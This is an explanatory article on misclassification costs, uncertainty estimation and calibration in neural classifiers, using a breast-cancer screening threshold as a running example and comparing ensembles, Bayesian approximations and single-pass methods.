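# Uncertainty and misclassification cost in neural classifiers for safety-critical use

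## From class probabilities to decisions with unequal costs

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a mammogram. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a large formula whose parameters a computer has adjusted on labelled examples. Its success is usually measured by accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, which counts every mistake equally. In medicine, driving and other safety-critical work, some mistakes do much more harm than others. If a screening test misses a woman's cancer, she may lose the months in which treatment would have worked, while a false alarm causes a healthy woman some worry and a further test. Cost-sensitive classification is the study of decisions in which errors have unequal costs. It requires a probability for each class and a cost for each possible error, but neural networks often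 give poor probabilities and people disagree about the costs.

### What a neural classifier outputs

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If z(i) is the logit of class i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all classes j.

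Logits of 2.2 for "no cancer" and 0 for "cancer" give probabilities of about 90% and 10%. A classifier ordinarily predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where y is the true class. If the woman in this example is healthy, the loss is 0.11; if she has cancer, it is 2.30. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2020) object in *Not all Mistakes are Equal* that, because the formula includes only the probability of the true class, cross-entropy does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose a scan shows cancer and the network gives "cancer" 60%. The loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% is on "benign lump", which leads to a follow-up appointment, or on "normal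 tissue", which sends the patient home.

The objection holds for the loss on a single example. But cross-entropy is also a proper loss, meaning that its expected value over many cases is lowest when the model reports the true probability of every class, including the wrong ones. If a network reached that minimum, a decision-maker could use its probabilities and apply the misclassification costs afterwards. Real networks fall short of it, and cross-entropy does not steer their remaining errors towards cases where they would do little harm.

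### The minimum-expected-cost rule

A cost matrix is a table R whose entry R(k,i) is the cost of predicting class i when the true class is k. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) call it a risk matrix and set the cost of every correct prediction to zero. The running example is the following matrix for a cancer screening test, where flagging a case means sending the woman for further tests and clearing it means sending her home.

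| True class | Predict "cancer" (flag) | Predict "no cancer" (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0 | 50 |
| No cancer | 1 | 0 |

Many texts swap rows and columns, among them the paper that set out the theory in its usual form, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule itself is the same in both layouts. The expected cost of predicting i is the average of its possible costs, weighted by the probability of each true class, and the best prediction is the i that minimises

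Σ p(k) R(k,i), summing over all true classes k.

With two classes this reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability of cancer, C_FP the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a miss). Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the woman is healthy. Clearing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, and solving for p gives

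p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In the running example the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. For the woman whose probability of cancer is 10%, "no cancer" is the more probable label, but clearing her has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, while flagging her has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The most probable label is the wrong decision for every woman whose probability of cancer is between about 2% and 50%. Elkan gives an example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. With three or more classes, a single threshold is not enough, and the classifier has to compute the expected cost of each label and compare them.

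Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number changes the unit, and adding the same constant to every entry changes the baseline, but neither affects any decision. Maximizing accuracy is equivalent to using a ratio of 1 to 1 and a threshold of 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide in screening because cancer is rare. Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012), in *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, counted 477 cancers in 48,744 mammography examinations. A program that cleared everyone would have been right 99% of the time, but at the costs of the running example its errors would have cost 23,850. Flagging everyone would have cost 48,267, so a classifier is useful only if its total cost is below 23,850.

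### What the rule assumes about the probabilities

The 2% threshold is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the women to whom a calibrated model gives a 2% probability of cancer, 2% have it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) scales the costs so that C_FP and C_FN add up to one, which makes the best threshold for a calibrated model equal to the cost of a false positive. A badly calibrated model can put patients on the wrong side of the threshold. If a network reports 1% for women whose true chance is 4%, the rule clears them at an expected cost of 2 each, whereas flagging them would have cost 0.96.

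A probability can also be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected, because the input does not determine the label. For example, a faint shadow on a mammogram may be cancer in one woman out of ten. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a scan comes from a machine that was not represented in the training data, and more data could reduce it. Either kind can produce an output of 10%, and the minimum-expected-cost rule then gives the same decision, although the 10% is a much weaker basis for that decision when it reflects unfamiliar input.

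Flores and colleagues also connect the training loss to costs through regret, which they define as the expected cost of a classifier's decisions beyond that of perfect prediction. For two classes, the average cross-entropy on a set of cases equals the regret integrated over all possible cost ratios, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each scaled false-positive cost c. The weight is 4 when the costs are equal and 52 at c = 1/51, where a false negative is fifty times worse than a false positive. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to unequal costs, but the weight is the same whichever error is worse.

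### Where the costs come from

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, say that domain experts can supply the costs and that work in the field usually assumes the cost matrix is known. *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, by Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, describes one procedure for getting costs from experts. Following the risk-management standard ISO/IEC 31010, experts rate the impact of each confusion on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Mistaking a bicycle for a motorbike, for example, could cause an accident if a car plans its overtaking around the other vehicle's expected speed. Look-up tables then combine the impact rating with how often the class turns up in use and how often the network makes the mistake. These ratings are easy to collect, but they do not supply the ratio that the minimum-expected-cost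 rule needs, since "very high" against "low" could mean 5 to 1 or 500 to 1.

Numerical costs can also be wrong if the entries do not share a baseline. Elkan's example is the cost matrix that came with a German dataset of loan applicants. It assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit and should be entered as a gain on good loans. This error distorts comparisons of total cost between groups with different shares of good customers. It does not change the decisions, because, as Ling and Sheng show, adding a constant to all the entries for one true class leaves the option with the lowest expected cost unchanged. With either matrix, the bank should refuse when the chance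 of default is above one in six. For the same reason, the running example can assign zero cost to a correctly flagged cancer, even though that woman also undergoes further tests, as long as 50 is the difference in cost between missing her cancer and finding it.

Breast screening has a real threshold close to the one in the example. Radiologists class a finding as "probably benign" when its chance of malignancy is 2% or less, and, as Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018) describe in *BI-RADS 3*, the patient then returns for imaging after six months instead of having a biopsy. According to Burnside and colleagues, the figure came from studies in which certain kinds of finding proved malignant less than 2% of the time, and practice extended it to all patients. It was not derived from a cost matrix. Burnside and colleagues tested it with a model that chooses each year between a biopsy and another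 annual mammogram to maximise quality-adjusted life years (years of life with a deduction for poor health). The model deducted two weeks of life for a biopsy at age 40, rising to four weeks at 100. The best threshold was 2% between the ages of 42 and 75, 1% below that range and 3% to 5% above it. By the two-class formula, a miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm at a threshold of 2%, 99 times at 1%, and 32 to 19 times at 3% to 5%. These figures depend on the two-week deduction, since a larger one raises the threshold, and the model leaves out the harms of cancer treatment. They still show that using one matrix for all patients is a simplification. Elkan makes the same point about card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent transaction is the size of the transaction.

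Asking the people who bear the consequences gives much more extreme ratios. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked participants to choose between a standard CT scan for bowel cancer and a version that would find more cancers but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most the questionnaire offered, and 27 of the 72 patients would not trade at all. Treated as costs, even the professionals' answers put the threshold at a cancer probability of 1 in 1,251. The study assumed that 1 in 500 people screened has the cancer, so the rule would send everyone of average risk straight to colonoscopy, making the scan pointless. This is a reason to doubt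 that such answers measure costs in the sense the rule requires.

A larger and more recent survey adds to the doubt. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between hypothetical screening programmes and no screening. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. About two-thirds looked mainly at deaths prevented, and their modelled probability of choosing a programme that brought harms and no benefits was 76% to 92%. It is hard to derive a cost ratio from such preferences. Dennison and colleagues conclude that public health bodies are responsible for appraising the evidence on benefits and harms. So in practice someone other than the patient often sets the ratio, and the choice is partly a value judgement that data on the classifier cannot settle.

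When experts disagree about the decision threshold, a classifier can be judged by its average performance over the disputed range. Guidelines for tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, have recommended it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared several models on breast cancer data by their average regret between 1.66% and 3%. One of them, a decision-tree model tuned to a threshold of 2%, had the worst cross-entropy over all cost ratios (0.193, against 0.155 for the untuned version) but the best within the disputed range (0.0123, against 0.0153). This approach makes it possible to choose a model without settling which of the three thresholds is right. Drummond and Holte (2005) report that expected cost under a range of cost matrices has been the preferred measure in cost-sensitive learning.

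Ling and Sheng mention a stopgap for when nothing is known about the costs. It sets the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equal to the ratio of healthy to sick cases, which would be 101 to 1 in Burnside's data. The threshold then equals the share of cancers in the population, so the rule flags anyone whose risk is above average. This is convenient, but the rarity of a disease does not necessarily reflect the harm of missing it.

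### Where cost enters

A developer can use a cost matrix in training, in the decision rule, or in the choice to abstain. Using it in training means changing the loss or the mix of examples to put more weight on avoiding high-cost errors. In the running example, a developer could keep every cancer case and only one in fifty of the healthy ones, which in theory has the same effect as moving the threshold from 50% to 2%. Elkan advised against this for the methods of 2001, arguing that rebalancing hardly changed what Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learned. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, in the decision rule. This is also practical for neural networks, because a hospital with different costs can change the threshold without retraining, but it depends entirely on the quality of the probabilities. Allowing the classifier to abstain and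 refer a case to a person adds another option to the matrix, with its own cost.

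## How a neural network's uncertainty is estimated

The minimum-expected-cost rule treats a network's probabilities as correct. An uncertainty estimate adds a number for each case that indicates how far to rely on those probabilities. The estimates that need the least computation use the ordinary output of one network. Others compare several networks or measure how far an input lies from the training data.

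### Scores from a single output

The simplest score is the confidence, which costs nothing beyond the prediction itself. Entropy takes in the other probabilities as well:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), summing over all classes i.

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, that maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the woman with a 10% probability of cancer, entropy is 0.33 nats. With two classes, entropy and confidence always rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. With three or more, they can differ. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have an entropy of 0.67 nats, while 60%, 20% and 20% have 0.95 nats at the same confidence.

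Neither score accounts for misclassification costs. In the running example, entropy peaks at a cancer probability of 50%. The decision is easy there, because clearing has an expected cost of 25 and flagging has an expected cost of 0.5. The expected costs are equal at a cancer probability of 1/51, where entropy is only 0.10 nats. A hospital that sought second opinions on its highest-entropy cases would mostly be reviewing women whom the rule flags anyway.

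Both scores also depend on chance in training. Training starts from random weights (the network's parameters), so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) trained 100 classifiers from different random weights on images in ten classes. The probability of the correct class varied widely between networks for one picture of a car, and less, but still noticeably, for an easier picture of a deer. Such variation often leaves the most probable label unchanged, but it matters more at a 2% threshold, since a woman might get 1% from one run and 4% from the next.

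### Several networks instead of one

If networks that fit the training data equally well give different answers for a scan, the data have not settled the answer. Bayesian neural networks turn this into a calculation. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and update it on the training data D to get a posterior. The prediction is an average over all possible weights w:

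p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the epistemic uncertainty shrinks. The integral is intractable for all but the simplest networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training must then learn a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the program draws S sets of weights, runs the network once with each and averages the results. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it needs so much computation that it is used mainly as a reference for judging faster methods.

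The Laplace approximation is applied to a network after ordinary training. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and derives its width from the curvature of the loss. The flatter the loss is around a weight's trained value, the more values fit the data and the wider the Gaussian is. Developers usually apply the method only to the last layer, which takes little computation but ignores uncertainty about the features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input.

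Monte Carlo dropout needs even less preparation. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run each input S times, and use the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than usual, and each prediction requires S passes. One weakness is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Another, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, is that the networks produced by dropping units are all closely related. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation have a similar weakness. The loss has many separate low regions, and networks from different regions can make different predictions for a new input, but these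 methods typically explore only the area around one region. They therefore tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

To build a deep ensemble, the developer trains M networks, commonly five, independently from different random weights and averages their probabilities. Because the runs end in different regions of low loss, the networks can disagree in ways that dropout does not reproduce. The method needs no special loss function or extra tuning, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, but it multiplies the computation for both training and use by M. *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, by Xue, Chung and colleagues, reports that training five networks on a table of diabetes data took 93 seconds, against 20 seconds for one. The extra time is trivial at that scale but can be prohibitive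 for a large model.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the members' logits instead of their probabilities shifts the resulting confidence. In the running example, this can reverse the decision. Suppose one member gives a woman a 10% probability of cancer and another gives 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 5%, so the rule flags her, but averaging the logits gives a value equivalent to about 1%, so the rule clears her.

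Developers of medical imaging software often reuse the networks from cross-validation, each trained with a different part of the data held out, as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that these networks are not a deep ensemble. If one network was trained without the few examples of a rare tumour, its disagreement with the others reflects those missing examples, not the uncertainty that would remain after training on the full dataset.

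### Splitting the total entropy

Several predictions for one input make it possible to divide the total entropy into two parts. With p_m for the probabilities from member m and p̄ for their average,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the individual members and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and the choice of member, I, measures how much the members disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

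Take two ensembles of two members each, both with an average cancer probability of 50%.

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

When both members give 0.5, all of the entropy is aleatoric, meaning that it is attributed to ambiguity in the scan. When they give 0.99 and 0.01, each has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, and the remaining 0.637 nats come from their disagreement. Confidence and total entropy are the same in both cases because the average prediction is 0.5 in each.

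The minimum-expected-cost rule uses only the average, so it flags both women, even though it would have cleared one of them if it had used only the member at 0.01. The split is useful when there are options besides flagging and clearing, such as collecting more training data or passing the scan to a radiologist.

Disagreement among networks can also reveal a loss of accuracy that a single network's confidence does not. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines brain tumours on artificially degraded scans. A single network became less accurate on these scans while its confidence stayed flat, but disagreement among three networks rose by about a quarter to a third.

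However, the mutual information of an ensemble with M members cannot exceed ln M. With two networks, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore at most 0.69 nats, even in a ten-class problem where total entropy can reach 2.30. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2023 work by Wimmer and colleagues showing that mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when there are more than two classes.

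### Distance and density in a single pass

An ordinary classifier's confidence mostly reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. A scan unlike any in the training data can lie far from that boundary and receive a confidence of 99%, and all the members of an ensemble may agree on its class. Distance-based and density-based methods instead compare the input with the training data, and need only one pass through one network.

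Some methods estimate uncertainty by comparing a new input's features with those of the training examples. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) keeps a centre for each class and scores an input by how close its features are to those centres. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features. A low density under this mixture indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

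These scores are worthless if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Xue and colleagues explain step by step, guards against this by limiting how far each layer's weights can stretch distances. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, the limit keeps distances between features within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

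L1 ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L2 ‖x − x′‖,

where h(x) stands for the features of x. A Gaussian process then replaces the last layer. It treats two inputs whose features are a distance d apart as similar to the degree exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The less an input resembles the training data, the larger the variance of its logits. An exact calculation would take work proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP approximates the similarities with a fixed set of random cosine functions and learns only how to weight them.

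Finally, SNGP uses the variance to shrink the logits towards zero, which moves the probabilities towards an even split. This can matter a great deal when costs are unequal. With "no cancer" at 0, a logit of −5 for cancer gives a probability of 0.7%. Halving the logit raises the probability to 7.6%, so a scan can cross the 2% threshold just because it is unfamiliar.

SNGP adds little training time. Xue and colleagues measured 28 seconds with it and 20 without it on the diabetes data, and almost no difference on images of handwritten digits. They also found that its variance had a correlation of 0.98 with distance in feature space, compared with 0.27 for a deep ensemble. That comparison favours SNGP because SNGP computes its variance from that distance. A fairer test used digits that the team had altered to differ from the training images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was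 27 percentage points for a single ordinary network, 16 for a single SNGP network, 11 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and 4 for an ensemble of ten SNGP networks.

Single-pass methods do not capture disagreement between different solutions, since they have only one. Gillis and Trappenberg add that these methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty are sensitive to the network's architecture and to details of training.

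### Ensembles against single-pass methods in 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods under a common protocol in *probly*, the broadest recent comparison. In one test they ranked images by total uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain share and measured accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every share from none to nearly all and plotted the accuracies as a curve. The area under the curve equals the average accuracy over all the shares. The table lists these areas alongside compute figures from Gillis and Trappenberg, given as multiples of the compute a single network needs. ImageNet has a thousand classes of photographs and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures.

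| Method | Training cost | Cost at use | Area, ImageNet | Area, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 2 | S | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Laplace approximation | 1, plus a fit afterwards | about 1 | 0.916 | 0.993 |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| SNGP | slightly above 1 | 1 | 0.892 | 0.991 |
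| DDU | slightly above 1 | 1 | 0.928 | 0.995 |

Deep ensembles had the highest area under the curve on ImageNet and tied for the highest on CIFAR-10 with two other ensemble-based methods. But their lead over a single network on ImageNet was only 0.8 percentage points. Part of that lead arises because averaging several networks makes predictions more accurate, which raises the whole curve even if the uncertainty estimates rank cases no better. DDU did slightly better than the single network on both datasets, with almost no extra computation.

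Attempts to build an ensemble with less computation did badly. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, reached 0.912 on ImageNet, and a version whose members share their early layers reached 0.902, both below the single network. Gillis and Trappenberg report a finding that BatchEnsemble's members behave almost identically, which would explain its result. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) instead combines copies of one network saved at intervals during training, which avoids training several networks. He reports state-of-the-art results for deciding when to abstain.

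SNGP's low score conflicts with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which describes SNGP as matching a deep ensemble. Their ratings draw on studies with different networks and datasets, and their main source for SNGP is the paper that proposed it. Hofman and colleagues ran every method themselves under a common protocol, so their results are the better evidence for now. On ImageNet they started from a network that was already trained, which may handicap methods that constrain the weights, as SNGP does. But on CIFAR-10 they trained from scratch, and SNGP still scored slightly lower than the single network.

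In other studies, ensembles did not consistently outperform the alternatives. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 with MoDEX, a new single-pass method. The ensembles were marginally more accurate (92.55% against 92.46%) and marginally better at detecting their own errors, while MoDEX did better on unfamiliar inputs. In medical imaging, *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares ensembles with test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of an image. Ensembles were significantly better on two datasets, significantly worse on a third, and not significantly different on the fourth.

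The areas in the table count every mistake equally. A method could score well on them and still give poor probabilities around 2%, where the decisions in the screening example are made, so the areas cannot show which method would have the lowest total cost of errors.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and the information it receives. For example, a shadow that is ambiguous on one mammogram may be easy to judge when compared with last year's image. The ambiguity is aleatoric for a network that is given only the current scan, even though more information would remove it.

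There is also evidence that the two estimates are strongly correlated in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the decomposition applies to them. For each of the twelve, the paper reports the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods, which include deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

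Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is to be expected, because ambiguous images are also scarcer in ImageNet and a network has learned less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used images labelled by several people and treated the labellers' disagreement as the true aleatoric uncertainty. This disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.45 with the networks' epistemic estimates, so the dataset alone does not explain correlations of 0.78 and above between the two estimates. However, the networks had all trained on plenty of data, and the estimates might separate better where data are scarce. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty better than dropout and two related methods. This is compatible with the high correlations, because the best of several methods may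 still separate the two kinds poorly.

Hofman and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty can be a poor guide for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. On one synthetic dataset with five classes, a deep ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy over the rounds of labelling when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. A single network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10 the two ensemble scores tied. In principle, epistemic uncertainty should be ideal for this task, because it should avoid wasting labels on cases that stay ambiguous whatever the network learns. The researchers suggest that the fault may lie in the estimates rather than in this principle.

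Because the decomposition failed, Mucsányi and colleagues chose a score for each task instead of a general measure of uncertainty. They paired an ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement about the label, as expected of a purely epistemic score. But the team had fitted it to corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

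In the same benchmark, the Laplace approximation was no better than an ordinary network at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. That can make it useful for a rule with a fixed 2% threshold, where accurate probabilities matter more than a good ranking. However, results on one dataset don't reliably predict results on another. The order of the methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the 13 tasks, so a hospital would have to compare the methods on its own scans.

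## Why confidence is miscalibrated, and how it is measured and corrected

The 2% threshold in the screening example depends on calibrated probabilities, which many neural networks do not provide. The probabilities are too extreme in some networks and too moderate in others. A correction often takes only seconds to fit. Measuring the error is harder, because researchers cannot observe the true probability for a single woman and have to estimate it from groups of cases.

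### What calibration requires

With two classes, let f(x) be the probability of cancer that the network gives for scan x. The network is calibrated if

P(cancer | f(x) = p) = p, for every value of p.

With more classes there are several versions of this condition. Full calibration applies it to the whole list of probabilities. If p(k) is the entry for class k in the list p, then

P(Y = k | f(x) = p) = p(k), for every class k and every list p.

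A network has class-wise calibration if its probabilities for each class match how often that class occurs. For example, 30% of all scans given a 30% probability of "benign lump" show one, however the network divides the other 70%. Top-label calibration applies only to the predicted class and requires, for example, that 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) chose top-label calibration because it is more practical, though weaker, and most published calibration figures measure it.

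Top-label calibration can miss errors in the predicted probabilities, even when there are only two classes. Suppose a network gives 1,000 women a 10% probability of cancer and another 1,000 a 90% probability. It predicts "no cancer" for the first group and "cancer" for the second, both with 90% confidence. If 5% of the first group and 85% of the second have cancer, the network is right for 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, or 90% overall. Its top-label confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet the network overstates every woman's probability of cancer by five percentage points.

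### Expected calibration error

A network rarely gives two scans exactly the same probability, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summing over all bins b,

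where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 75% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 94% | 3 | 1.8 |

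The ECE is 4.8 percentage points. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points here.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Merging the four bins into two, 60–80% and 80–100%, lowers it to 2.8 points with no change in the predictions. In the first merged bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, because the calibration errors of the original bins cancel. Very narrow bins can make the ECE too high, because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with 90% confidence, the observed accuracy will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average, by chance alone.

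Studies do not agree on how to bin predictions. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Fifteen equal-width bins are too coarse for screening. The top bin runs from 93.3% to 100% confidence, so it includes every woman whose predicted probability of cancer is below 6.7%, and opposite errors above and below the 2% threshold can cancel.

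A low ECE also does not make a network useful. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, a model that gives every woman a 1% probability of cancer has an ECE of zero. But at a 2% threshold it clears everyone and misses all 100 cancers, at a cost of 5,000. A second model gives 9% to a group of 1,000 women that includes 90 of the cancers, and 0.11% to the other 9,000. This model is also calibrated, but its errors at the same threshold cost 1,410, with 910 for false alarms and 500 for ten missed cancers.

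Proper losses do reflect the difference. One is the Brier score, which for two classes is the average squared difference between the stated probability of cancer and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). It is 0.0099 for the first model and 0.0092 for the second. A proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error reflects how poorly the model separates the classes, and it would remain after perfect calibration. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to compare corrections. A correction that uses only a network's output cannot reduce its refinement error, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration and can be measured without choosing bins.

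ECE favours correction methods that assign one probability to each bin, because ECE is itself calculated using bins. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, call this circular and show that ECE with fixed bins can rank the worse of two models first. Berta and colleagues observed the same problem on real data, where binning methods scored well on ECE but made the Brier score worse.

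### Why training leads to overconfidence

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a network that minimised it on unlimited data would be calibrated. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit every label in them. After that, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger. For the healthy woman with logits of 2.2 and 0, doubling the logits raises the probability of "no cancer" from 90% to 99% and cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. The loss falls in this way across the training data, where every prediction is already right. For a new patient who has the same logits but does have cancer, the doubling raises the loss from 2.30 to 4.41.

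Guo and colleagues found that a network's probabilities can get worse while its labels become more accurate. They trained a 110-layer network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images rose. A developer who stops training at the lowest error will therefore tend to select an overconfident network.

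The same study found that ECE rose with network depth and width, with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), and with weaker penalties on large weights. The researchers did not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 16.5% for ResNet-110 and 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. These results led to a widespread belief that more accurate networks are less well calibrated.

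### Newer architectures

Minderer and colleagues tested that belief on 180 image classifiers. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two recent designs without convolutions (filters that slide across an image), were accurate and well calibrated. Larger models within a family still tended to have a higher ECE, but differences between families mattered more. The amount of data used in pretraining, the first round of training on a large general dataset, had no consistent effect. For one convolutional network, the ECE after correction stayed between 1.8% and 1.9% whether pretraining used 1.3 million images or 300 million. For a larger network of the same family, it varied between 2.4% and 3.1%, with no steady trend.

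By 2025 the strongest image classifiers were typically underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 9.4% against 3.8%). The newer models combine new architectures with heavier pretraining and regularisation (measures against overfitting), so the comparison does not show which of these caused the underconfidence.

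Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. In screening, however, underconfidence can raise the expected cost of a decision. If a woman's true probability of cancer is 1% and an underconfident network gives 3%, the rule flags her at an expected cost of 0.99, whereas clearing her would have an expected cost of 0.50.

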